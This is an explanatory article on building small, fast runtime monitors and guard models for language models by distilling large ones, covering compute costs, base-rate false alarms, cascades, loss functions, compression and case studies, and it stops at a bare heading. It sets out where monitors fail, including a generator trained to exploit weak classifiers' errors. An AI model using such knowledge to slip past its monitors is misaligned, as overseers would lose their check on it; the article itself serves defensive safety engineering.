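# Distilling large language models into small, fast monitors

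## Runtime monitors and why they are made small

A runtime monitor is a program that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for risk while the system is running. The idea is older than large language models. Software engineers who cannot prove in advance that a program is correct can instead check each run against a formal specification while it is running. Ferrando (2025) describes this practice, called runtime verification, in *Watchdogs and Oracles*. Machine learning researchers use "monitoring" more loosely. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, uses the word for any continuous observation of a deployed system, from an engineer's periodic inspection to a fully automated alarm. Monitors for language models have to be mostly automated because no staff could read all the traffic.

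Developers also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training methods not robust enough to rely on alone, so they and their employer, Google DeepMind, add monitoring.

### What a monitor watches and what an alarm does

The simplest monitor reads only the user's prompt. Kramár and colleagues study this kind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. But an attacker can scatter a request across the prompt in harmless-looking pieces that the model puts together only in its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, therefore describes a monitor that scores the reply too. As the model generates tokens (words and pieces of words), the monitor takes them in batches and judges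 each batch together with the prompt. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks after every token.

Monitors can also inspect each step taken by an agent, a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or sending email. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring of all tool-using work in the model's external deployment for misaligned behaviour, meaning misconduct by the model rather than by a user.

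When the score is high enough, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system responds in a way the operator chose beforehand. It may block the reply, cutting it off midway. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) proposes a milder version, in which the system interrupts the reply and prompts the model to answer again using the monitor's explanation. The system may instead escalate the case to a person or to a monitor that uses more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several levels of escalation for the company's internal traffic, from lightweight classifiers through a reviewing model and an investigating agent to human responders. Or the system may only log the score and carry on. Developers often start with logging because it shows how a monitor would behave on live traffic before it can do any damage. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in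 this shadow mode throughout December 2025.

These monitors can do either of two jobs. A monitor that looks for harmful content judges content that already exists, and a careful human reader could check its verdict immediately. A monitor that predicts failure estimates whether an unfinished run will end badly, even if nothing has gone wrong so far. In Ferrando's example of a self-driving car, a model trained on driving logs infers from a pedestrian near a crossing that braking is likely, which lets the monitor estimate the chance of a safety violation before one occurs. Such a forecast can be checked only by letting the run finish, so if the alarm stops the run, nobody learns how it would have ended.

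### The price of watching everything

A language model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives the usual rule of thumb: a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to a monitor of 4 billion parameters and get about 8 billion operations for every token it reads. (Where a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, as many large ones do, N counts those.)

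The rule makes it easy to estimate how much computation a monitor adds. A monitor as large as the monitored model that reads everything the model reads and writes needs about as much computation as the model does. Kramár and colleagues cite this possible doubling as the reason to look for a method that needs less. A monitor a tenth of the size adds about a tenth. The estimate is too low for long texts because it leaves out attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) count 1.72 billion multiply-and-add steps per token for the weights of one small model, and a further 1.88 billion for attention once the text reaches about 16,000 tokens. An agent's transcript can easily be longer than that.

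Actual deployments support this estimate. Anthropic's first system of this type, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model, even after its developers had moved to a smaller base model to save money. OpenAI describes the monitoring of Astra as having a "significant compute cost". *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts how investigators at the evaluation organisation METR used large models to examine the traces of a hack by a swarm of agents, including some 1,300 transcripts. The fees came to roughly $400,000 for this review, which was done after the hack, with no user waiting for a response.

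A blocking monitor makes users wait, and its size is only part of the reason. On a current Nvidia data-centre chip, Manohararajah and Thangarasa timed a 14-token verdict at 26.8 milliseconds for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 39.0 milliseconds for one with 4 billion. They are designing a rival chip, which gives them a reason to emphasise the delay, but few people would notice it in a chat. Delay grows much faster with the amount a monitor writes before it decides than with its size. *RealGuard* (2026) compares guard models, which are separate models that check whether a conversation breaks a safety policy. Of two guards with 8 billion parameters each, the one that answers in about three tokens took 29 milliseconds, while the one that first writes out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds but was clearly more accurate.

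That kind of wait may be tolerable for an agent. The monitor in *StepGuard* (2026) writes almost 200 tokens per check, which takes about 0.6 seconds. Its checks take 2.5 seconds per task, or 7% of the task's total time. Large monitors also need more hardware. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), monitoring with the open model gpt-oss-120b added 1.42 seconds to an answer that took 4.91 seconds to generate, and used two extra processors.

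Operators can hide some of the delay by letting the main model start its answer while the monitor is still processing the prompt, as *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* does. This reduces waiting time but not computation. The verdict may also arrive after the user has read the text, a risk that Manohararajah and Thangarasa point out for late checks in general. With an agent, the verdict may arrive after an email has been sent.

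So developers choose a monitor's size for each place in the system. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a 0.8-billion-parameter guard to run on every request and a 4-billion-parameter guard for deployments that can tolerate more delay to catch more of the ambiguous cases.

### How to score a monitor

Most monitors put out a number, and someone has to pick the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm or escalates. At a given threshold every case falls into one of four groups: harmful and flagged (true positives, TP), harmful and missed (false negatives, FN), harmless and flagged (false positives, FP), harmless and passed (true negatives, TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

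- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags; the false-negative rate is one minus recall
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low

For a failure predictor, "failing" replaces "harmful". When a monitor sorts cases into several categories, macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category.

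Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so results at a single threshold show little about how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones. To measure this separation, researchers plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, called the AUPRC. They also use the AUROC, which is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate and equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

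Recall is calculated only from harmful cases and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so both stay the same whether harm is common or rare. The same is true of AUROC, which is calculated from those two rates. Precision, F1 and AUPRC all depend on the proportion of cases that are harmful.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90%.

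| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A monitor that flags one harmless conversation in a hundred produces over a hundred false alarms for each true one. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 11,000. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless cases, the monitor in the middle column would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94, and a developer who saw only those figures would probably ship it.

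The general formula, with π for the share of harmful cases, is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies it to detectors of AI-generated images and finds that it can reverse their ranking. If 1% of images are synthetic, an ensemble that had looked better than a single detector has a precision of 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the single detector, because the ensemble flags over nine times as many genuine images.

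Network security had this problem long before AI monitoring did. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the researcher Axelsson with the original argument and reports later measurements from a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01%, or about two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Nearly half of the alerts correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason, so better pattern-matching alone would not have removed them.

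Monitors for agents show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors for agents under an attacker's control. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, one detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs contain attacks and the threshold is set to catch 80% of them. At the same threshold, its precision falls to 0.004 when 0.1% of runs contain attacks. The study also finds that the detectors flag harmless runs that resemble attacks more often than other harmless runs, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows which harmless runs were tested.

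One way to deal with this is to account for the rarity of harm when choosing the threshold. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. False alarms on legitimate security questions that look like attacks count less than half as much as a miss, because they consider an occasional mistake there acceptable. Another way is to run the monitor less often. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, such as a large money transfer, where attacks make up a larger share of cases and a false alarm is easier to justify.

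The most widely used remedy is a cascade, in which a small monitor checks all traffic and passes doubtful conversations to a larger, better one instead of blocking them. Wrongly blocking ten thousand users is a serious problem, but ten thousand conversations are only 1% of the traffic, so passing them to the better monitor takes about a hundredth of the compute it would need to read everything. In the shadow run by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. A cascade doesn't catch the ten harmful conversations that the small monitor let through, because the better monitor never receives them.

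### Four views on the small monitor

Few people dispute that a monitor that checks everything must use little compute. Ferrando, writing about cars and medical robots, expects large models will often be too slow and engineers will need distilled ones. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher, by penalizing the student whenever its verdicts differ from the teacher's.

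Researchers disagree about what kind of model a small monitor should be. Some favour a small text classifier that reads the same text as the teacher did. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) shows how small such a classifier can be. It uses a compact model to turn the prompt into a list of numbers, which a simple statistical classifier then sorts. Together, the two take about 38 milliseconds and catch over 94% of unsafe prompts. Others prefer a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations. These are internal numbers the model already computes, so the probe adds almost no computation. Another approach trains failure predictors on the recorded outcomes of past runs instead of the teacher's judgments. Some researchers doubt that any small monitor should make the final decision, and would keep a large model for the cases that matter, often as a prompted judge, a general model that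 follows written instructions without special training.

These views differ on three questions. How much accuracy does the small monitor lose, and on which cases? Does it keep working under distribution shift, when the data in use differs from the training data? And how would an operator find out that it had stopped working, given that a student that agrees with its teacher on every case also shares all of its mistakes?

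## How a large model's judgement is transferred to a small one

Distillation began as a way to replace ensembles, which are groups of models that are more accurate together than any one alone but must all run on every case. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate large ensembles. The networks had a thousandth of the ensembles' parameters and were often just as accurate. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes the method as running unlabelled data through the large model, recording its scores, and training the small model on those scores instead of the original labels.

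A small model can be more accurate when it learns from a large model's scores than when it learns from the original labels. Ba and Caruana compared the two methods on a speech-recognition task, using small networks of about 12 million parameters. The network trained on the labels had an error rate of 23.1%, while the one trained on an ensemble's scores had 21.6%. The ensemble itself had an error rate of 18.5%. The small network was therefore capable of a better solution than ordinary training found.

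Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method and gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their large network made 67 errors on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors.

### From unlabelled text to a working monitor

Developers of monitors still follow the 2006 procedure, with a large language model or a large guard as the teacher. For example, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) at a Brazilian company set out to build a guard that runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, they describe collecting about 97,000 training prompts from 24 public datasets. They also set aside a gold set of 6,361 test prompts,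 including harmless ones that look harmful, with labels that don't come from the teacher. They deleted any training prompt that also appeared in the gold set.

The collected text needs no labels, so a developer can gather a lot of it. Ba and Caruana advise using far more text than the teacher trained on and avoiding the teacher's training examples, because the teacher may have memorised their answers.

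Next, the teacher scores everything. da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta, as their teacher because it did best of the several guards they ran on the gold set. Its macro-F1 was a modest 0.517, and a student trained on its labels also learns its errors. The recipe corrects some of these errors with a rule that the teacher may not label any request safe if it comes from a dataset made up entirely of harmful requests.

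Training then adjusts the student's parameters to bring its scores closer to the teacher's. This raises the student's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right.

The last step is to set the thresholds. In the Brazilian recipe, the student scores each of seven kinds of harm separately. Each score has its own threshold, 0.5 by default, which an operator can change without retraining the student.

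An experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows how much this step can matter. They removed every image of a 3 from the material used for distillation. The student then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because its scores for "3" were too low across the board. Adding a constant to those scores cut the errors to 14. In a yes-or-no monitor, adding a constant to the score has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so a student that seems to miss a kind of harm may only need a different threshold. (The 14 is a little flattering, since the researchers chose the constant on the test images themselves. An operator should use separate labelled cases.)

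The student's training data contained no images of the digit 3, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

### The loss function

Those probabilities are soft labels. A hard label is the plain yes or no that remains after rounding. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from where it should be, and the usual loss for distillation combines the teacher's soft label with the true label where there is one. For a yes-or-no monitor, let p be the teacher's probability that a case is harmful, q the student's probability, and c the true label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Then

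loss = (1 − λ) × KL(p‖q) + λ × CE(c, q)

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

CE(c, q) = −[c ln q + (1 − c) ln(1 − q)]

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The second is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives the true answer a low probability. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) set it to 0.5 for a small guard model in *HarmAug*. Text without a true label has no c, so only the first term applies.

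Training changes q by changing the student's logit, the raw score z that is converted to a probability by q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient, the slope of the loss as z changes, is q − p for the KL divergence term and q − c for the cross-entropy term. When the gradient is negative, training raises z.

Suppose the teacher gives a conversation a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.6. The KL term is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09, and the gradient is −0.2. If the developer rounds the teacher's answer to 1 first, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and the gradient doubles to −0.4.

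| Training target | Loss at q = 0.6 | Gradient at q = 0.6 | Gradient at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, 0.8 | 0.09 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Hard label, 1 | 0.51 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

As the last column shows, training with the soft label stops raising the student's output once it reaches 0.8, while training with the hard label keeps raising it towards 1, however unsure the teacher was.

Soft labels preserve the teacher's uncertainty. Rounding them would give the same label to a case that the teacher scored at 0.55 and one that it scored at 0.99. This is a particular problem for a cascade, which can pick out uncertain cases only if the student gives them middling scores.

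The two gradients add up to q − [(1 − λ)p + λc], so the combined loss pulls the student towards a weighted average of the teacher's probability and the true label. If λ is 0.5 and the teacher gives a probability of 0.8, the target is 0.9 for a harmful case and 0.4 for a harmless one. If λ is 0.1, the target for the harmless case rises to 0.72, and the student learns to raise the same false alarm as its teacher.

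Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the true labels considerably less weight than the teacher's. But their teacher misclassified fewer than one digit in a hundred, and teachers of safety monitors are rarely that accurate. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) drops the KL term entirely for cases where the teacher's verdict contradicts the true label. This works only on data that already has true labels.

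### Temperature, and whether soft labels help

Large models are often so confident that their soft labels are nearly hard. Labels of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same as training targets for the student, though the teacher's logits for them are about 4.6 and 6.9. Hinton and colleagues widen the gap between such labels by dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At T = 5, the two labels become 0.71 and 0.80.

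The student trains at the same temperature and returns to T = 1 in use. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients from the soft labels roughly in proportion to 1/T², so developers multiply the soft-label loss by T² to keep its weight relative to the true-label loss. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits. Ba and Caruana had trained on logits directly, which worked better in their experiments than using the KL divergence.

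It is less clear that soft labels help a yes-or-no monitor. Hinton and colleagues argue that their value lies largely in the probabilities assigned to wrong answers. For a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the student learns from the difference. But a yes-or-no monitor has only one wrong answer, so its soft labels carry only the teacher's degree of doubt. Lee and colleagues tried several temperatures on their guard and got the highest AUPRC at T = 0, which is the same as using hard labels, so they used hard labels throughout. AUPRC measures ranking, so rounding the labels evidently did not harm the student's ranking of cases. It may still have made the student's probabilities less trustworthy, which AUPRC doesn't measure.

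*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) finds that a mixture of hard and soft labels works better than either alone when the student is a language model. In that paper, a "hard label" is text the teacher wrote, which is often all a developer can get from a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden. Because results vary this much, a developer with access to the teacher's probabilities should probably try both.

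### Learning from the teacher's reasons

Even a soft label is only one number per case. A large language model can also write out the reasons for its verdict, which can then be used as training material. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write its reasons along with its answers. They then trained much smaller models to produce the answer when the input began with one prefix and the reasons when it began with another. The training loss is the error on the answers plus a weighted error on the reasons.

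After training, the student receives only the first prefix, so it writes no reasons and the extra training adds no computation at run time. On one logical inference dataset, students trained this way on an eighth of the examples did better than students trained on all of them without reasons. On another benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM itself, though none of the tasks involved safety.

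Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested the idea on guard models at Nvidia. They gave the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, each conversation with its correct label and asked it to explain the label. Its reasons therefore justify a known answer, and the researchers had to filter out some that mentioned having been given it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student on examples of which half included reasons and half did not, with a marker at the start to indicate which kind of output to produce. The table compares the student's average F1 scores with those of a model trained only on labels.

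| Training | At run time | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Verdict only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Half with reasons | Verdict only | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Half with reasons | Writes reasons first | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, the student kept the full benefit without writing any explanation. The gain is small but larger than the variation between runs, which was typically under 0.005. Writing out the reasons still helped with custom policies, which are rules that an operator supplies at run time. Some of these contradict what the guard learned in training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. A plausible interpretation is that training can build fixed rules into the parameters, but a guard has to reason through new rules when it applies them.

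The reasons can be short. Guards that trained on one-sentence reasons of about 15 tokens, and wrote equally short ones at run time, scored 0.841 on the standard tests, the same as guards that used reasons of about 300 tokens.

Training on reasoning can also help a much smaller student. Prem added a "Reasoning" field to the training examples for *MiniGuard-v0.1*, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, and left the field out at run time. By Prem's own measurements, macro-F1 on a public benchmark rose from 85.0 to 88.6.

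As a middle course, some researchers replace the written reasons with a fixed amount of extra computation. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, first train a guard to write its reasons in steps. Then, one stage at a time, they delete a step from the training text and replace it with a hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally, which they feed back into the model as if it were the next word. Six hidden states eventually replace the whole explanation. The resulting guard uses 13 tokens per query and takes 0.34 seconds, compared with 289 tokens and 4.4 seconds for a guard of the same size that writes its reasons, and both have a macro-F1 of 83.8. When the researchers skipped the six states at run time, macro-F1 fell to 80.9, so the extra computation accounts for some of the guard's performance. They warn that biases picked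 up from the teacher may be harder to notice in a guard that doesn't write out its reasons.

Islam and colleagues save more time by processing all the substitutes for the teacher's written argument at once. Their student, a guard model, appends 32 learned tokens to the prompt: eight for the case that the prompt is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen for weighing the two. The training loss pulls the student's hidden states at those positions towards the teacher's hidden states for the matching part of its argument. A check that took the teacher 9.8 seconds takes the student half a second. The student has 8 billion parameters, so it saves time but not memory.

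A second component can write an explanation on request, which brings the total time to 2.8 seconds. It learned by imitating the teacher's explanations and runs after the verdict, so its text reconstructs how the teacher would have argued. An auditor can't rely on it as a record of why the student reached its verdict.

Other developers keep the written reasons despite the extra computation. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learns from a teacher's reasons and still writes its own before each verdict, so that auditors can review them. This review has limits, since a model's stated reasons don't always match what determined its answer.

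### Pruning and quantization

All these methods train a student of a given size, but developers can also shrink a model directly. Pruning removes parts that contribute little, which reduces computation because a model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, usually 4 or 8 instead of 16. It doesn't change the number of operations, but it makes each one faster and reduces the memory needed. On a phone, memory is usually a tighter limit than computation.

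In *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) used both, along with distillation, to fit a Meta guard model onto a phone. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small general language model that takes up about 2.8 gigabytes in the format their phone software requires.

The developers first pruned the model. It passes each token through 16 blocks in sequence, and each block adds to the numbers it receives. They measured how similar each block's output was to its input over a large sample of training data, and removed the four blocks that changed their input least, since these contributed little. They then measured how strongly each unit in the widest layer of the remaining blocks typically responds, and used this to cut that layer from 8,192 units to 6,400. Pruning reduced the model to 1.12 billion parameters and 2.1 gigabytes.

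The small model was then quantized to 4 bits per parameter, which allows only 16 values, the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To convert these back into ordinary numbers, the model multiplies them by a scale factor shared by each group of 256 parameters. This factor is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7.5. If the largest value is 0.15, the factor is 0.02. A parameter of 0.033 is then divided by 0.02 and rounded to 2, which the model converts back to 0.04.

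Millions of such small errors can add up, so the developers trained the model with the rounding switched on to let the parameters settle at values that still work after rounding. That reduced the file to 0.9 gigabytes. The table that translates words into numbers made up 23% of the parameters and tolerated rounding without this extra training. Rounding it saved another 0.4 gigabytes.

The last cut is possible only because the model performs a single task. A general language model computes a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens, but a guard needs only 20: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers of the harm categories and some punctuation. Removing the rest shrank the output layer from 263 million parameters to about 41,000 and brought the file down to 440 megabytes, less than a sixth of the original.

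The developers used distillation to recover accuracy, training the shrunken model to match the output probabilities of a Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters. On their internal test data, its F1 was 1.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary training on labels. This gain was useful, but most of the guard's ability came from the pretrained model and the labelled data.

On a Motorola phone's CPU alone, the guard takes up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token and then generates at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so nearly all of the wait is spent processing the conversation.

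Its accuracy depends on the language. In each cell of the table, the first figure is F1 and the second is the false-positive rate, both on Meta's internal test set.

| | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Llama Guard 3, 1B, uncompressed | 1B, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 / 4.0% | 0.899 / 9.0% | 0.904 / 8.4% |
| Spanish | 0.875 / 2.3% | 0.840 / 8.4% | 0.855 / 8.4% |
| French | 0.943 / 3.6% | 0.939 / 1.2% | 0.873 / 7.2% |
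| German | 0.877 / 3.2% | 0.851 / 6.0% | 0.847 / 13.5% |

In English, the compressed guard is slightly better than the uncompressed one of the same family, though it flags twice as many harmless conversations as the 8-billion-parameter model. In French, compression multiplied the false alarms by six. The compressed guard's F1 matches or beats that of the uncompressed one in four of the eight non-English languages and is lower in the other four.

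Prem had a similar problem with milder, 8-bit quantization. It did not lower the score of the company's guard on the public benchmark, but on data from real use, the guard's macro-F1 relative to that of a much larger guard fell from 92.3% to 91.1%.

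## The case for a small text classifier taught by a large model

A small classifier that reads only text is a separate program from the model it monitors. It doesn't need access to that model's parameters or internal computations, so a company that rents a model over the internet can put its own classifier in front of it and keep the classifier when it changes supplier. The classifier can also run on modest hardware. Of the guards in the previous section, Meta's fits on a phone and the Brazilian one needs only an ordinary processor. An auditor can test a frozen copy on any text without running the monitored model. When the classifier misses something, engineers can retrain it without risk of damaging the monitored model.

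All of this would also be true of a small classifier that did the job badly, so the case depends on how closely a student can match a large model's judgements.

### HarmAug: more varied examples for the student

Lee and colleagues wanted a guard model for phones, which have 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory and usually let an app use only a small part of it. Like the Brazilian developers, they used Llama Guard 3 as the teacher. Their student was DeBERTa, a 435-million-parameter encoder, which is a model that reads a whole text in one pass and outputs a score without generating any text.

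The researchers had a labelled dataset, WildGuardMix, but its harmful instructions were too much alike. A student trained on it alone tends to do well on texts like those in the dataset and poorly on others. So they had a small language model write 100,000 more harmful instructions, and other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each. Each instruction gave three training examples: the instruction alone, with the refusal, and with the harmful answer. The teacher labelled all of them. The table gives averages over four public benchmarks.

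| | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Student, WildGuardMix only | 435 million | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student, with the added instructions | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |

Varied data matters because a student learns the teacher's judgement only on the texts in its training set and must extrapolate to all others. Clustering software sorted the original instructions into 65 groups and the enlarged set into 332. The pattern of gains is roughly consistent with this explanation. AUPRC rose by 0.09 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and by 0.07 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. It fell slightly on WildGuardMix's own test cases, which resemble the original training data. Swapping in synonyms and deleting random words, a cruder way to add variety, raised average AUPRC to 0.816 but lowered F1.

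It is odd that a student should beat its teacher, and the separate F1 scores show where the lead comes from.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix, test cases | 0.685 | 0.758 |

The student has an advantage on WildGuardMix because it trained on another part of the same dataset. Most of the rest of its lead over the teacher comes from ToxicChat. Without ToxicChat, the teacher is ahead on average, by 0.782 to 0.771 in F1 and very slightly in AUPRC. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard trained on WildGuardMix, also does much better than Llama Guard on ToxicChat, so the student's success there is probably due more to WildGuardMix's labels than to its teacher. The student seems to have lost some accuracy where its teacher was good and made up for it where the teacher was poor. That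 is still impressive for a model about an eighteenth of the teacher's size.

The type of student matters as well as its size. A 184-million-parameter DeBERTa matched the teacher's average F1, while one with 71 million parameters scored only 0.644. A student built on Qwen2, a text-generating model with 494 million parameters, ranked cases less accurately than even the smallest DeBERTa.

Lee and colleagues measured costs by running the WildGuardMix test cases on a rented Nvidia data-centre chip.

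| | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 124 billion | 132 billion | 0.74 billion |
| Time per token (microseconds) | 173 | 722 | 43 |
| Peak memory | 28.8 GB | 22.6 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Cost of the whole run | $0.083 | $0.180 | $0.022 |

The first row looks too favourable to the student. At two operations per parameter, Llama Guard should need about 16 billion operations per token, so the student would use roughly a twentieth of the teacher's computation rather than less than a hundredth. Time and cost, which matter more to an operator, both fell by about three quarters.

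Average scores are weak evidence of how a student behaves when something is searching for its mistakes. HarmAug reports a relevant experiment, which trained a language model to write prompts that draw harmful replies from a target model, a common way to find weaknesses before release. A guard must score each attempt during this training, and using the student instead of the teacher cut the time from 17 hours to 9. The student gave the resulting prompts an average score of 0.83, and the teacher gave them 0.82. When two older small classifiers did the scoring, they gave the resulting prompts 0.84, but the teacher gave them zero. The generator had learned to exploit those classifiers' errors, and it found no comparable gap between the HarmAug student and its teacher.

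### Looking up similar cases

Some mistakes come from missing facts that training on old data can't supply. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a music app for "songs like 'I Deserve to Bleed'". The request looks alarming unless the guard can recognise the song title. The paper's system, ADRAG, developed at Apple, stores past queries with their correct labels. For each new query, it finds the most similar stored ones and places them before the query in the student's input.

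The student has 149 million parameters, and the teacher has only 395 million. The teacher first trains alone. Then the two train together, with the student matching the teacher's probabilities as they change. Finally, the teacher stays fixed while the student keeps training to match it.

Lookup can also mislead the teacher. For example, "I don't like the black color" may retrieve a racist sentence with nearly the same wording. On a hate-speech test where 71% of the retrieved material was misleading, adding lookup to ordinary training lowered F1 from 0.528 to 0.471. The developers therefore also trained the teacher on bad lookups, including contradictory labels, loose matches and typing errors, and its F1 on that test recovered to 0.516.

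Apple's main claim is that the student reaches 98.5% of WildGuard's performance, with an average F1 of 0.849 against 0.862 on eight test sets from outside the training data. A check takes under 6 milliseconds including the lookup, compared with about 47 for WildGuard. The student also beats GPT-4, now an old model, on average, but only because GPT-4 scored very poorly on one of the eight sets. GPT-4 is slightly ahead on the other seven.

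It is less clear how much of this is due to distillation and lookup, because a 395-million-parameter model trained on labels in the ordinary way, without a teacher or a store of cases, averaged 0.842 on the same eight sets. The method helped more in a harder test, in which all the training data came from a single dataset. The ordinary model averaged 0.557 over six test sets in that test, and the much smaller student averaged 0.592.

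These scores can't be compared with HarmAug's. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.486 in Lee and colleagues' paper and 0.925 in Guo and colleagues'. Most of the gap is probably due to Guo and colleagues' use of a weighted F1, which averages the scores for harmful and harmless cases in proportion to their numbers. Most ToxicChat prompts are harmless, so a guard can miss many harmful prompts and still score high. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with Nvidia, the testing firm Artificial Analysis says there is "no common standard" for evaluating guard models.

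### What MiniGuard's two percentages measure

Prem reports that MiniGuard, its 0.6-billion-parameter model, reaches 99.5% of the accuracy of Nemotron Guard, an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, on the English test cases of Nvidia's own safety dataset. Those cases resemble MiniGuard's training data. On traffic from a live product, which doesn't resemble that data, MiniGuard reaches 91.1% of Nemotron's macro-F1. An operator should plan around the lower figure and remember that both are relative to Nemotron's scores, so neither shows how often Nemotron is right.

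One of Prem's training steps shows how misleading the benchmark could have been. The developers averaged the parameters of the three best versions of the student. This barely changed macro-F1 on the benchmark, from 89.3 to 89.2, so a team that tested only there would have had no reason to keep the step. On live traffic, however, Prem measured a rise from 87.2% to 92.3% of Nemotron's macro-F1, the largest gain of any step.

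On the same traffic, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard scored 82.1% and the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 72.1%. So a small model trained for the job did better than a general-purpose guard many times its size. However, the Qwen guards may draw the line between safe and unsafe in a different place, which would lower their scores regardless of their ability. MiniGuard costs 67% less to serve than Nemotron and runs 2.5 times as fast. It accepts the same prompts and produces the same output format, so an operator can swap one for the other without rewriting anything.

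### Decision models

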